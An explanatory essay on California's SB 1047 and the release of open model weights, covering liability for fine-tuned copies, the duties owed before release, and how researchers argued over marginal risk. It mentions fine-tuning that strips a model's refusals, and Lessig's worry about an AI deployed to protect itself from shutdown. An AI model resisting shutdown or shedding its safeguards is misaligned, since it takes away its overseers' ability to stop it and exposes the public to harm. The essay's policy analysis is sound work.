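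The surer way to hold a developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy was through its duties for the original model. The bill banned releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. If a stranger could turn the published weights into a weapons adviser for $200,000, the Attorney General could have argued that the original model enabled the harm, whatever the legal status of the copy. The developer's safety protocol also had to explain in detail how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning and removing safeguards, whatever the cost. A developer that ignored cheap fine-tuning in its tests would therefore have broken the law even if the resulting copies were not derivatives.

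The literal reading would have mattered most where fine-tuning gave a model a dangerous ability it had lacked. If someone only removes a model's refusals, the dangerous knowledge was already in the published weights, so the link to the developer is fairly direct. If they instead train the model on specialised data about pathogens, the developer could argue that its own model was safe and the danger came from the new data. The broader definition would have let the Attorney General rely on the risk posed by the copy itself.

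Even then, the final text counted a harm as critical only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model, or of a derivative, had caused or materially enabled it. According to the sponsors' summary, judges would often have asked whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. If another available model would have been just as good a starting point, the developer would probably not have been liable under either definition.

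## What a developer still owed before releasing weights

Lawmakers exempted downloaded copies from the shutdown duty, but three other duties still applied to those copies. Before publishing the weights of a covered model, a company had to assess what other people might do with them and keep them private if the risk was unreasonable. These duties remained through every round of amendments, although lawmakers relaxed the standard a developer had to meet.

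### Testing, safeguards and the ban on release

The first duty, in section 22603(a)(3) of the California Legislature's final text, began before training. The testing procedure in the developer's protocol had to cover the model, its derivatives, and the chance that someone would use the model to create another covered model.

Section 22603(b) required the developer to complete the risk assessment and put "appropriate safeguards" in place before release, including safeguards against harm from derivatives. The developer also had to take reasonable care to make the actions of the model and its derivatives traceable, as far as reasonably possible.

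Section 22603(c) banned developers from releasing a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

The bill's clauses on shutdown, cybersecurity and incident reports made a developer responsible only for derivatives it controlled. The three duties owed before release had no such limit, so they could stop a company from publishing weights even though the shutdown clause could not.

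A company that keeps its weights private can meet such duties by controlling access and can add new safeguards when old ones fail, while one that publishes its weights has to rely on what it did to the model before release. Howard, who co-wrote an early paper on fine-tuning language models, gave the example of Dolphin, a modified version of the Chinese model Qwen 2. Making Dolphin took about 0.03 percent of the original's training time. Qwen 2's answers described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China, while Dolphin's described it as a sovereign state. Many people would welcome that change, but the same technique can remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon.

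If an open-weight model's safeguards do not last, its developer has to be confident that the model poses no unreasonable risk without them. Otherwise the only lawful choice is to keep the weights private. Understanding AI reached this conclusion about Meta in July 2024, before the standard was loosened.

Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, made a similar complaint after the August amendments. He was head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, so he had an interest in the outcome. He objected mainly to the duties to prevent misuse and to trace what models do. He wrote that developers had to "guarantee" that nobody could use a model to cause $500 million in economic losses, even after someone spent $10 million modifying it. The final bill required no guarantee, and its definition of critical harm covered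 only some economic losses.

Brooks compared the tracing duty to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The comparison fit the bill's February text better, because that version required developers to make harms traceable to "any user responsible". The Assembly privacy committee deleted those words in June, so the final bill required only that harms be traceable to the model. Even that would be difficult when a copy was running on a stranger's computer, but developers needed to take only reasonable care.

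### From excluding a possibility to taking reasonable care

The limited duty exemption lifted most of the bill's duties, including the shutdown duty. The February version called the exemption a positive safety determination and required a developer claiming it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The April version kept that test.

Suppose Meta had trained a successor to Llama 3.1 large enough to be a covered model. To claim the exemption after training, Meta would have needed to test the model, including by having outside experts fine-tune it to try to bring out dangerous abilities. It would then have had to reasonably rule out that the model came close to having any. This is hard to show, because the experts may have failed only because they did not find the right method. The bill offered a shortcut for a model that would score lower on every relevant benchmark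 than either a smaller model that plainly lacked such abilities or a model already exempt, but this would not have helped a company with one of the strongest models in the world.

Without the exemption, Meta could still have released the model, but only if it had reasonable safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained. A closed developer could meet those conditions by controlling access. The exemption mattered more to open-weight developers because it was the only route to release that did not depend on safeguards continuing to work.

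A California Legislature comparison of the two wordings shows that by 5 June the standard was "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. The bill specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Meta would have needed good grounds for confidence but would not have had to exclude every realistic possibility. The February text had already used the phrase, requiring a protocol that gave reasonable assurance against hazardous models or the harms they might cause.

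The exemption disappeared two weeks later. The California Chamber of Commerce, like the AI Alliance, had objected to requiring developers to decide before training whether a model qualified, which the Chamber called a "perpetual catch-22". Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that complaint and added a better reason to remove the exemption. They argued that because the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely.

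The committee also replaced "hazardous capability" with the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, which shifted the test from what a model could do at its worst toward the danger of releasing it. It dropped a separate ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it made the ban on release firmer. The earlier wording required developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model. After consulting a dictionary, the staff worried that this arguably required a company only to try its best not to release it.

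| Text | What the developer had to show | When it could not release the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | To be exempt, that it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability; otherwise, a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" | It had to "refrain" if an unreasonable risk remained |
| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" in both cases | Same |
| 20 June | No exemption; "reasonable assurance" that the model and its derivatives posed no unreasonable risk | If there was an unreasonable risk that either "can cause or enable" a critical harm |
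| Final text, August | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk | If there was an unreasonable risk that either "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm |

The August change to reasonable care shifted attention from the model to the developer's conduct. Meta would have had to do what a reasonable company would have done in its position, and it could have met that standard even if its model later proved dangerous. The bill listed four considerations for courts, none of them conclusive: the quality of the safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The comparison with other developers could have hurt an open-weight developer if its closest competitors all kept their weights private and could therefore offer stronger safeguards.

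Reasonable care also seemed to answer a question from Understanding AI, which had asked whether Meta could defend a release under the earlier standard by arguing that a model that helps attackers may help defenders even more. People can turn trucks into bombs, but nobody would ban trucks for that reason. Mowshowitz argued in August that reasonable care does weigh costs against benefits. Negligence law generally does this, but the bill's four considerations did not mention the benefits of a release, so Meta's lawyers could not have been sure how much weight a court would give those benefits.

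The August amendments did not add a reasonable-care standard to the ban in section 22603(c). Read literally, the ban applied if an unreasonable risk existed, even if the developer had tested the model carefully and missed it. Mowshowitz wrote that a developer would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care, which is more generous to developers than the wording. A court might well have agreed with him by judging the risk on what the developer could have known at the time. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives some support to this reading by defining an unreasonable risk as one that "a reasonable person would not find reasonable".

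### Limits on liability

The bill excluded several kinds of harm, including harm from information available elsewhere. Until June, this exclusion had covered any harm that was not significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The committee's staff pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the maker could just as easily have used a knife. The new exclusion covered only information, and its final version did not count other covered models as public sources, so a developer could not excuse its model by showing that a rival's gave the same answers.

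The bill also excluded harms from software that used a covered model if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause them. If a criminal added a chatbot to a working hacking tool only to write the tool's menus, the model's developer would not be responsible.

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the safety duties, although employees could go to court over retaliation for whistleblowing. The February version of the bill required the Attorney General to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law, but the final version made suing optional.

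The February text allowed injunctions only after harm or in response to an imminent threat, but put no such condition on fines. The final text reversed this, limiting fines for breaking the safety duties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety and removing the condition on injunctions. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that meant $10 million and then $30 million. Courts could also award damages, including punitive damages, and the bill did not cap them, so they were the greater threat to a company that could afford such a model.

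Injunctions mattered most for open weights, because an order made after release could not recall copies people had already downloaded. But the Attorney General might not have known enough to ask for one in time. Developers had to submit a redacted protocol before training, and the Attorney General could request the full version. The statement of the final risk assessment's results was not due until 30 days after release. Unless a whistleblower came forward, the state would have had to decide whether to seek an injunction before release mainly on the basis of the company's plans.

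### What negligence law already required

Anyone harmed by a careless developer could already sue. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cites section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". That rule covers models and losses of any size, and SB 1047 left it in place. Mowshowitz therefore saw the bill mainly as a transparency law. He thought a company that could not take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe would have been unwise to publish its model even without the bill.

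SB 1047 would have set much the same standard as ordinary negligence law but exposed developers to greater legal risk. If a criminal modified a downloaded model and used it in an attack, a developer sued for ordinary negligence could argue that it had no duty to protect the victims from a stranger's crime, or that the crime was the real cause of their losses. SB 1047 would have made the first argument much harder in a case brought by the state, because it expressly required developers to guard against harm from modified copies. The bill would also have given the Attorney General a reason to act before anyone was hurt, and created a written record of what the developer knew.

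Brooks's remaining objection was that "reasonable" and "appropriate" were vague, and that a company would learn what they meant only at trial. This is true of negligence law in general, and most businesses live with it. But a developer of open weights cannot correct a mistake by withdrawing the product, so it has more reason than most to wait until the law is clear. Mowshowitz thought the alternatives were worse: a fixed checklist written by officials, or strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was.

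### Regulating deployment instead of release

Howard proposed in *What policy makers need to know about AI* that the law should regulate deployment but not release. By release he meant giving other people a model's weights and code, and by deployment, running a system that uses them, whether for the public, as with ChatGPT, or inside a company. He reasoned that weights are only a list of numbers and cannot do harm until someone connects them to inputs and outputs. Whoever runs the system can also monitor it and put people in charge of its decisions, which nobody can do with weights alone. He wrote that if developers had to show that a model was safe before release, they could never release it, since anyone can quickly change what it does.

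Howard wrote on 17 June about the 5 June text, which required reasonable assurance rather than proof and concerned only mass harm. But his distinction between release and deployment does put responsibility on the people best placed to prevent many accidents. A company that lets a model operate machinery knows far more about the dangers than the company that trained it. SB 1047 already covered deployment by the original developer, including most internal use. Howard's proposal would therefore mainly have removed the duties attached to release and extended the others to anyone who deployed a large enough model.

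He suggested extending regulation to any system whose models together took more computing power to train than the threshold. He did not discuss the burden this would put on startups. A startup that built its product on a large open model would have become a regulated deployer, whereas under SB 1047 it had no safety duties unless it did a great deal of its own fine-tuning.

Malicious users are the more serious problem. Someone who downloads a model to attack a water supply is deploying it by Howard's definition, but will not test it for safety or install monitoring, and no regulator will know the system exists. The attack is already a crime, so a deployment rule adds nothing. Howard accepted part of this, writing that another developer could always remove a system's safeguards and that regulation "can only define legal and illegal behaviors". He thought the same was true of computers, encryption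 and the printing press, all of which he believed had done far more good than harm.

His proposal would therefore suit accidents and abuse of hosted services, but it would leave malicious downloaders to the criminal law. That may be enough for fraud, where the police can catch the offender and the victims can recover. It works poorly for a weapon that kills thousands of people, because the punishment comes too late. SB 1047 was written mainly for harms on that scale, and for those the company that publishes the weights is the last party the law can reliably reach. Whether the law should make the company withhold the weights depends on how much the model would add to what an attacker could already do.

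### What the state would have had to prove

Suppose in 2027 a company publishes the weights of a covered model that cost $150 million in computing power to train. A stranger spends $20,000 fine-tuning the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then follows its instructions to disable part of California's power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

The Attorney General would first have to show that the company broke one of its duties, which the attack alone would not prove. If the company had tested the model only with its refusals intact, its testing would have been plainly inadequate. If its tests had shown that an unrestricted version could plan attacks on a power grid and it published the weights anyway, the state would have a strong case under the release ban. The case would be much weaker if thorough tests had found nothing alarming. The state would then have to show that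 a reasonable developer would have found the danger, or persuade the court to read the ban literally.

The state would also have to address the exclusions. Harm would not count as critical if the model had only repeated what an ordinary person could find in published manuals. Harm from precise instructions that combined several obscure weaknesses might well count, even if a rival covered model could have supplied them.

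The state would also have to show that publishing the weights caused or materially enabled the attack. The bill did not define "materially enabled". Mowshowitz took it to mean a significant contribution that made a difference to the outcome, which is close to the sponsors' reading. On that reading, the company most at risk of liability would be one whose open model was far ahead of any other the attacker could have downloaded.

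To win a fine, the state would have to connect the harm to the violation. This would be difficult if the company's only fault was leaving out a safeguard that the attacker could have removed in an afternoon, because including it would not have prevented the attack. The state would then have to argue that the company should not have published the weights at all. Against the operator of a hosted model, the state could argue that monitoring would have caught the attacker.

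If the state had won, the fine for a first violation could have reached $15 million, and the court could also have awarded damages for the $600 million loss. The bill banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but its clause on fines required only some injury, property damage or an imminent threat. If engineers had stopped the attack after $30 million in damage, the Attorney General could still have sought a fine by proving that the release had carried such a risk. The grid's owner could also have sued for negligence, with or without SB 1047.

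## Arguments among researchers who shared the worry

Better drafting could have settled which copies a developer had to be able to shut down, and whether a cheap fine-tune counted as a derivative. But people who took AI catastrophe seriously also argued about whether a company should be free to publish the weights of a very powerful model at all. Drafting could not have resolved that disagreement, and the reasons they gave bear on almost any law about releases.

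The bill's academic supporters explained their reasons most fully in the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, which urged Newsom to sign. About 80 people signed it, including Russell, Hinton, Bengio, Lessig and Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student in computer science at MIT. Despite their differences, they wrote that they generally thought the risk of future AI systems "enabling mass harm is real". Many of them worked with both open and closed models every day, so their work could have suffered if companies stopped publishing weights.

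Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) sent Wiener the main letter from the other side. They supported ensuring "that AI is responsibly developed and deployed", a goal almost anyone could support, however unlikely they thought a catastrophe. When Mozilla (2024) published the letter on its blog, it called the harms that the bill targeted "as of now theoretical". After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom to look for alternatives that would address "concrete AI risks". The three organisations still made several of the best arguments for open weights, and a researcher worried about catastrophe could accept all of those arguments.

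### A release that nobody can undo

Once a company publishes a model's weights, the academics wrote, the model "can never be taken back". A mistake about a hosted model may last only days, but a mistake about published weights lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. A company that withholds a model can still publish it next year, when it knows more, so waiting is worth something even when disaster is unlikely.

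The value of waiting to publish a model's weights depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing now rather than in a year would bring other people $1 billion in benefits, that a year of testing would reveal any danger, and that publishing a dangerous model would lead to a disaster costing $50 billion. Waiting would certainly forgo the $1 billion, so it is the better choice only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2 percent. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand should favor publishing now. So should someone who expects another developer to publish an equally capable model within the year, because waiting would then prevent nothing.

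Dean Ball, a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, disputed this step of the argument in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. He accepted that models might become too dangerous to publish, and that Meta or another rich company might publish one anyway. But he did not think either was bound to happen, and he wrote that this was "manifestly not the world we live in today". If it were, he added, a law like SB 1047, particularly as amended, would be among the lightest ways of preventing the harm. Ball accepted that a release is permanent, but he did not think anyone had yet shown enough danger for that to matter.

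The bill's supporters could agree with much of this. The academics wrote that they were especially concerned about models more advanced than any that existed, and the bill covered only such models. Members of Congress had objected that there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, replied that nobody claimed such casualties had happened and that the bill was meant to prevent them. He added that there was little evidence of mass casualties from bioengineering either, and asked whether that was a reason not to regulate it.

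The remaining disagreement is about timing. A law passed after a dangerous model is released cannot reach the copies, which favours passing one before the first such model appears. But legislators who act before anyone has seen the danger may regulate the wrong models. The bill's $100 million test suggests that this was a real possibility, because it would have exempted increasingly powerful models as computing got cheaper.

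### Why an advocate of open software signed

Lessig's signature surprised people because he had spent much of his career defending openness. He founded Creative Commons, whose licences let authors share their work freely, and served on the boards of the Free Software Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he said he still held those beliefs, but that believing in GNU/Linux, the free operating system, did not commit him to "every single risk being open to the world to exploit".

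His opponents thought the experience of open-source software was evidence against his view. When a program's code is public, many people can find, report and fix its flaws, which makes it safer. The AI Alliance argued that outsiders who can examine model weights likewise find weaknesses, and that this improves the security of closed models as well as open ones. Mozilla also cited open-source software's long history of reducing risk.

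Lessig called the comparison with software "obviously fallacious" and pointed out that nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country nuclear bombs. That analogy is too strong, because nuclear weapons do not also help people run small businesses or do scientific research. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that people who run a faulty web server install the repair because they are the ones at risk. If researchers find that an open model will help design a weapon, the developer can train a safer version, but the person who wants the weapon will keep using the old one. Openness improves security against flaws that harm a model's own users, but it does much less about a user who wants to harm somebody else.

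Lessig's other reason was that computer scientists do not know how to control advanced AI. He worried especially about someone deploying a system "with a directive to protect itself" against anyone who tried to disable it. A company could in principle cut the power to such a system on its own servers, but once the weights were published, nobody could be sure of finding every copy. "You basically have a bomb that you're making available for free," he said, adding that there was no sure way to defuse it.

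He did not think this was true of the models available in 2024, which he considered unlikely to pose a significant risk. He also thought that poorer countries would get access to AI only through open projects. In an article for *The Economist*, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024), he argued that people must balance what they can learn from weights against the risk of misuse, and that "at some point, that risk is clearly too great". He told Transformer that "maybe you wouldn't worry" if there were switches built into computer chips that could stop a dangerous model, safeguards that other people could not remove from open weights, and better methods of controlling AI.

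A switch in the chip would survive changes to the model, unlike a switch in the weights. It would work only if the dangerous copy ran on chips that had the switch, and somebody would have to decide who could use it. That would give a company or a government new power over what people run on their own machines, which many of Lessig's old allies would find hard to accept.

Lessig was less convincing when he played down what the bill would do. He wrote that it did nothing to "restrict access" to models and only required developers to adopt protocols that would make them safer. But it also banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He and the other signatories of the academics' letter were more candid, writing that liability would give developers a reason to avoid publishing weights where the risks were "real and unreasonable", and that this would not be a bad thing.

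### Whether liability leads companies to the right decision

A company that publishes a model gets good publicity and any business that follows, while other people suffer most of the harm if the model helps someone attack a power grid. The academics argued that such a company will take too many risks unless the law makes it pay for harm caused by its carelessness. SB 1047 would still have let companies decide alone whether to publish, but it would have held them responsible for the result.

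Several AI developers had already committed, at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The academics welcomed the commitments but thought that commercial pressure would weaken them, and that without a law the more careful companies would fall behind less careful ones. Bengio told TIME that he worried technology companies would not solve these risks on their own while "locked in their race for market share".

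The academics went further and argued that liability could not stop a release that ought to happen. If the prospect of damages made a profitable release unprofitable, they wrote, "that could only be because the developer itself believes" the risk of catastrophe is too high. Mowshowitz told Understanding AI much the same thing about open-weight developers: "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped."

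A company may fear the courts more than it fears its own model. Understanding AI observed that big companies and their lawyers are conservative, and that if one possible reading of a law would cost millions of dollars, a good lawyer will advise caution. Meta might have believed its next model was harmless and still kept the weights private, because it could not be sure a jury would agree after an attack.

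The second reason is that the publisher of an open-weight model gives most of the benefit away. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model would be worth $2 billion to the startups, universities and hospitals that downloaded it but only $50 million to the company that published it, and that the expected harm is $100 million. Society would be far better off with the release, but a company that had to bear the whole expected harm would lose $50 million and so would not publish. A developer that sells access to a closed model keeps more of the benefit, so it has more reason to accept the same legal risk. Equal liability would therefore discourage open releases more than closed ones, even if the two were equally dangerous.

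The gap may be smaller than this example suggests. When Meta released Llama 3.1, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that publishing its server and data centre designs had saved the company billions of dollars because suppliers standardised on them. He evidently expected Meta to gain some of the benefits of open models in a similar way. The final bill also used a negligence standard, so a company that took reasonable care would not ordinarily have had to pay for the harm. These points weaken the objection, but they do not establish that liability could stop only a release that the developer itself thought too dangerous.

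### Who is best placed to prevent the harm

The academics thought the cost of a catastrophe should fall on "the actors best placed to prevent the harm" rather than on the victims. This is a standard idea in accident law. If a factory can prevent a fire for $1,000 and its neighbours could do so only by spending $1 million, the law should give the factory the incentive to prevent it.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face accepted something very close to this. They wrote that lawmakers should divide responsibility according to how far developers and deployers can "either cause or mitigate harms". But they drew the opposite conclusion, because they had a different offender in mind. They argued that nobody can reasonably expect the developer of a word processor to give an assurance that no one will ever use it to write a ransom note. They thought it equally unreasonable to expect open models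 to control what their users do, and added that such control would seriously harm users' privacy.

The comparison with a word processor works only if the model contributes as little as a word processor does to a ransom note, which a kidnapper could write by hand. The academics were thinking of a model that lets somebody do what they otherwise couldn't, and the maker of such a model contributes much more. The bill's final text dealt with the kidnapper's case by requiring that the model had materially enabled the harm, but the three organisations wrote before that change.

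The opponents' point about privacy is stronger, and supporters of the bill did not really answer it. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep patients' records in the building. If it uses a hosted model, it sends the records to a company that may watch for misuse. That monitoring makes the model easier to police but less private. SB 1047 did not require anyone to monitor downloaded copies, but if it had persuaded companies to stop publishing their best weights, more people would have had to use monitored services.

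Several critics wanted the law to apply to the people who use a model rather than the people who make it. Howard, for example, proposed regulating deployment. *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, published in Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, proposed that developers answer only for "known harms native to the model" and that the law otherwise regulate the systems that deploy it. The word "native" leaves room for dispute. If a model has learned from its training data how to make a pathogen more infectious, its developer could hardly claim that someone else added that knowledge. The word "known" protects developers more, and it could reward a company for not looking for harms in its model.

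In response to all such proposals, the academics asked "what is the 'application'?" when a malicious person with no regard for the law uses a model to do enormous damage. They agreed that the attacker should be responsible, and that anyone who deploys AI in a dangerous setting should answer for the risks, but they did not accept that this relieved the developer of all responsibility. Howard's proposal would have left such an attacker to the criminal law.

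Lessig also addressed the claim that open-source licences already settle the question of liability. Free software usually comes with a licence disclaiming its developers' responsibility for what it does, which Lessig thought sensible for ordinary economic losses. But he noted that software licences do not bind the law of negligence. If someone used a model to attack the power grid, the people who lost electricity would not have agreed to the model's licence. Given how great the possible harm is, he saw no good reason to exempt software developers from the duty of care that everyone else owes.

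Jernite raised a different problem when he complained that the bill overlooked public and non-profit developers, which suggests that lawmakers had the wrong kind of developer in mind. He told Goldman that the models these groups train play "an indispensable role in the scientific understanding and informed regulation of the technology". A company with a large legal department may be better placed to prevent harm than a group of volunteers and university laboratories.

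Few such groups could spend $100 million on one training run, which weakens his objection. But the bill valued computing power at market prices, so a coalition given free time on a government supercomputer could have crossed the threshold without having $100 million, or the money for lawyers and auditors. Lawmakers could have treated such a group differently from Meta by offering public projects free testing or legal help, without excusing them from the duty to take care.

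### Safety research that needs the weights

For people who fear advanced AI, the most troubling argument against the bill was that it might slow safety research. Some of that research needs only a model's answers, but interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, needs the weights. A researcher might look for the parts of a model that become active when it gives an answer it was trained to avoid, then change those parts to see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers outside the company can't do that with a model that returns only text.

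Stella Biderman, the executive director of EleutherAI, had argued for open research in similar terms before a US Senate forum on AI. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she asked for more funding so that the United States could keep its lead in both innovation and AI safety, and warned against a trend of "secrecy and privatization". She was not writing about SB 1047, and open research can mean much more than published weights. But her statement helps to explain why EleutherAI thought restrictions on openness would harm safety as well as business.

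Others applied the argument directly to the bill. Joseph Gonzalez, an associate professor at Berkeley, was one of 228 people who signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto it. He wrote that SB 1047 would "kill" the development of open models, which he considered essential to AI research, including safety research. In June, a coalition of policy groups that included the International Center for Law & Economics was more cautious. It accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model but thought the bill would gradually phase out open models near the frontier of AI capability, and so hold back interpretability and safety research.

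The academics who supported SB 1047 acknowledged that open models "can improve our ability to do certain kinds of research". But they noted that researchers in other fields sometimes decide that some work is too risky to do, and thought the same might be true of some future AI research. Their argument carries some weight because the bill's drawbacks would have affected them too.

The practical loss would also have been smaller than Gonzalez suggested. Researchers would have kept every open model already released. Companies could still have published models below the threshold without any duty under the bill, as well as larger models that did not pose an unreasonable risk. Scientists can often use smaller models, which are cheaper to run, to develop early-stage methods for reading a model's internal workings.

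Some of the loss would have been real, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a much more capable one, and the most capable models most need examining. A developer could let researchers study its private weights, but it would choose them and might prefer friendly ones. Mozilla and its partners valued open models partly because researchers, campaign groups and regulators can test them without asking permission. The annual audit that the bill required would have given access to one firm, hired by the developer.

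The safety research argument works poorly against a ban on dangerous releases because everyone receives the same file. If a model could help a small group make a weapon, publishing it would let many more people study the danger, but it would also give that group what it needed. Safety research is a strong reason to publish models that are capable but not yet dangerous, which a cautious company might have withheld under a vague law even though the law allowed their release. Once a model can do serious harm, researchers have more reason to ask for supervised access than for publication.

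### Who controls the strongest models

Open weights also affect who has power over AI. Zuckerberg argued that they would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, said in July that open-weight models let "more small players" bring their ideas to market. Understanding AI suggested that SB 1047 could have split the market if training costs rose past $100 million but not so far that Meta gave up on open weights. Companies would have kept the strongest models private, leaving everyone else to build on much weaker open ones.

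The two worries here need different answers, and one is about business. If a startup must rent its model from a competitor, the competitor can raise the price or change the terms. Li made a similar complaint about universities, whose students study open-weight models and already have far less data and computing power than the big companies. CalChamber (2024), the business lobby's news page, quotes her asking how institutions could train the next generation of AI leaders without access to proper models. These are serious drawbacks, but someone who thinks a release might help to kill thousands of people would probably accept them.

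The other worry, about political power, is harder for people who fear catastrophe to dismiss. If AI becomes as powerful as Hinton and Bengio expect, the few companies or governments that control the best systems could use them against everybody else. Keeping the weights private would then protect the public from terrorists but leave it more exposed to those who control the model. Widely available weights would give other people some means of resisting.

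The academics did not discuss the concentration of power in their letter. Their nearest point was that decisions about releasing powerful models should not be left to companies "that don't face any accountability for their actions". This is fair as far as it goes, because Meta alone chose to publish Llama 3.1 and was free to keep the next model private. Understanding AI raised the possibility that training would become so expensive that not even Zuckerberg could afford to give the results away. Open weights are a fragile check on power if they depend on one of the richest companies in the world continuing to publish its models.

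A company can stop publishing new models, but it cannot withdraw the copies people already have. Neither can a government that wants its critics to lose them. This permanence is what makes a dangerous release so serious, but it also makes open weights a protection against whoever controls AI. Someone who fears both terrorists and overly powerful companies therefore has to decide which danger is greater for a given model.

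SB 1047 proposed one measure against concentration, a public computing service called CalCompute that would have given more people the resources to build AI. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face praised it as a way to make innovation fairer. It would have helped universities do their own research, but it was much less likely to replace a published model from Meta, because training one such model could have used up a public service's budget.

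### What divided them

People disagreed most about how dangerous the next models would be. Dan Hendrycks, who headed the bill's most important sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, saw an 80 percent chance that powerful AI systems would pose an existential risk in the coming years, according to Understanding AI. In their letter of 7 August, Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell called the risks "probable and significant enough" to make testing and precautions necessary, according to TIME. Researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" in a statement reported by CalChamber. They also feared that the bill would deter open releases.

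Ball and Lessig took opposite sides on SB 1047 mainly because they disagreed about whether the danger was close enough to legislate for.

An overall estimate of AI risk does not determine the right policy on open weights. Lessig wrote that most people speak of the risks in probabilities, such as "a 10 percent chance in 10 years". Someone who accepts such an estimate may think that most of the danger comes from what leading companies do with their own private systems, and very little from downloadable models. They may also fear human extinction but consider $500 million in damage, one of the bill's thresholds for critical harm, too small a loss to justify withholding a useful model from the public. Such a person could oppose SB 1047 while taking catastrophe as seriously as Hendrycks did.

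The two sides were less clearly divided over the value of openness, because nearly everyone agreed that open weights were useful. People who value them more will accept more risk. In the invented example of the company that can wait a year, waiting becomes worthwhile at a 4 percent chance of danger instead of 2 percent if the model's yearly benefit doubles to $2 billion. The researchers' estimates of danger differed by much more than that.

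People who otherwise agreed could differ over how far to trust legal standards. The academics liked that SB 1047 did not prescribe particular tests. They called it flexible because it referred only to reasonable care and evolving standards, and they thought liability would encourage companies to develop better methods. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face objected to this openness. They called the definition of "reasonable assurance" open-ended and said developers would find some outcomes "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". The University of California group thought the methods for assessing a model's capabilities were unscientific.

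The academics answered that developers were already testing their models and had promised to continue, so it made no sense to wait for the science to mature before requiring tests. This argument is persuasive for the largest companies, which had made those promises, but less so for a research coalition that had promised nothing and would have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable.

Amendments could address this last kind of objection, as the August change to reasonable care partly did, but they could not resolve the disagreement about the danger itself. That disagreement was about how much a published model would add to what an attacker could already do, and whether a developer could build safeguards that would survive fine-tuning.

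## What evidence says about the risk of release and lasting safeguards

When researchers argued over SB 1047 in 2024, they had little evidence about how much danger a release adds or how durable safeguards are. By late 2026 they had much more. Government institutes had measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking tests, and researchers had built new safeguards and defeated some of them.

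### Marginal risk as researchers saw it in 2024

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. By this measure, publishing a chatbot that can describe a dangerous virus adds little danger if an encyclopedia describes it just as well. The paper came out in February 2024, the month Wiener introduced SB 1047. Its co-authors included Biderman and Jernite, whose organisations later asked him to change the bill.

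An analyst using their method starts by naming the threat and who poses it, since a lone hacker and a government have very different resources. The analyst then works out how serious the threat already is without open models, what defences exist, and what evidence there is that open models add to it. Existing filters, for example, can catch scam emails whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that writes convincing scams may add less danger than it seems to. Finally, the analyst asks how easily society could defend against any added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

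Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to check seven published studies of misuse, on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

They also applied their method to two cases and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically searches for security flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this, nobody had shown that criminals were using open models for it, and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users had already adapted open image models to depict particular people and good defences were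 hard to imagine.

On biological weapons, they cited two recent studies that found people with a language model had no significant advantage over people with only the internet in getting the information needed for an attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle.

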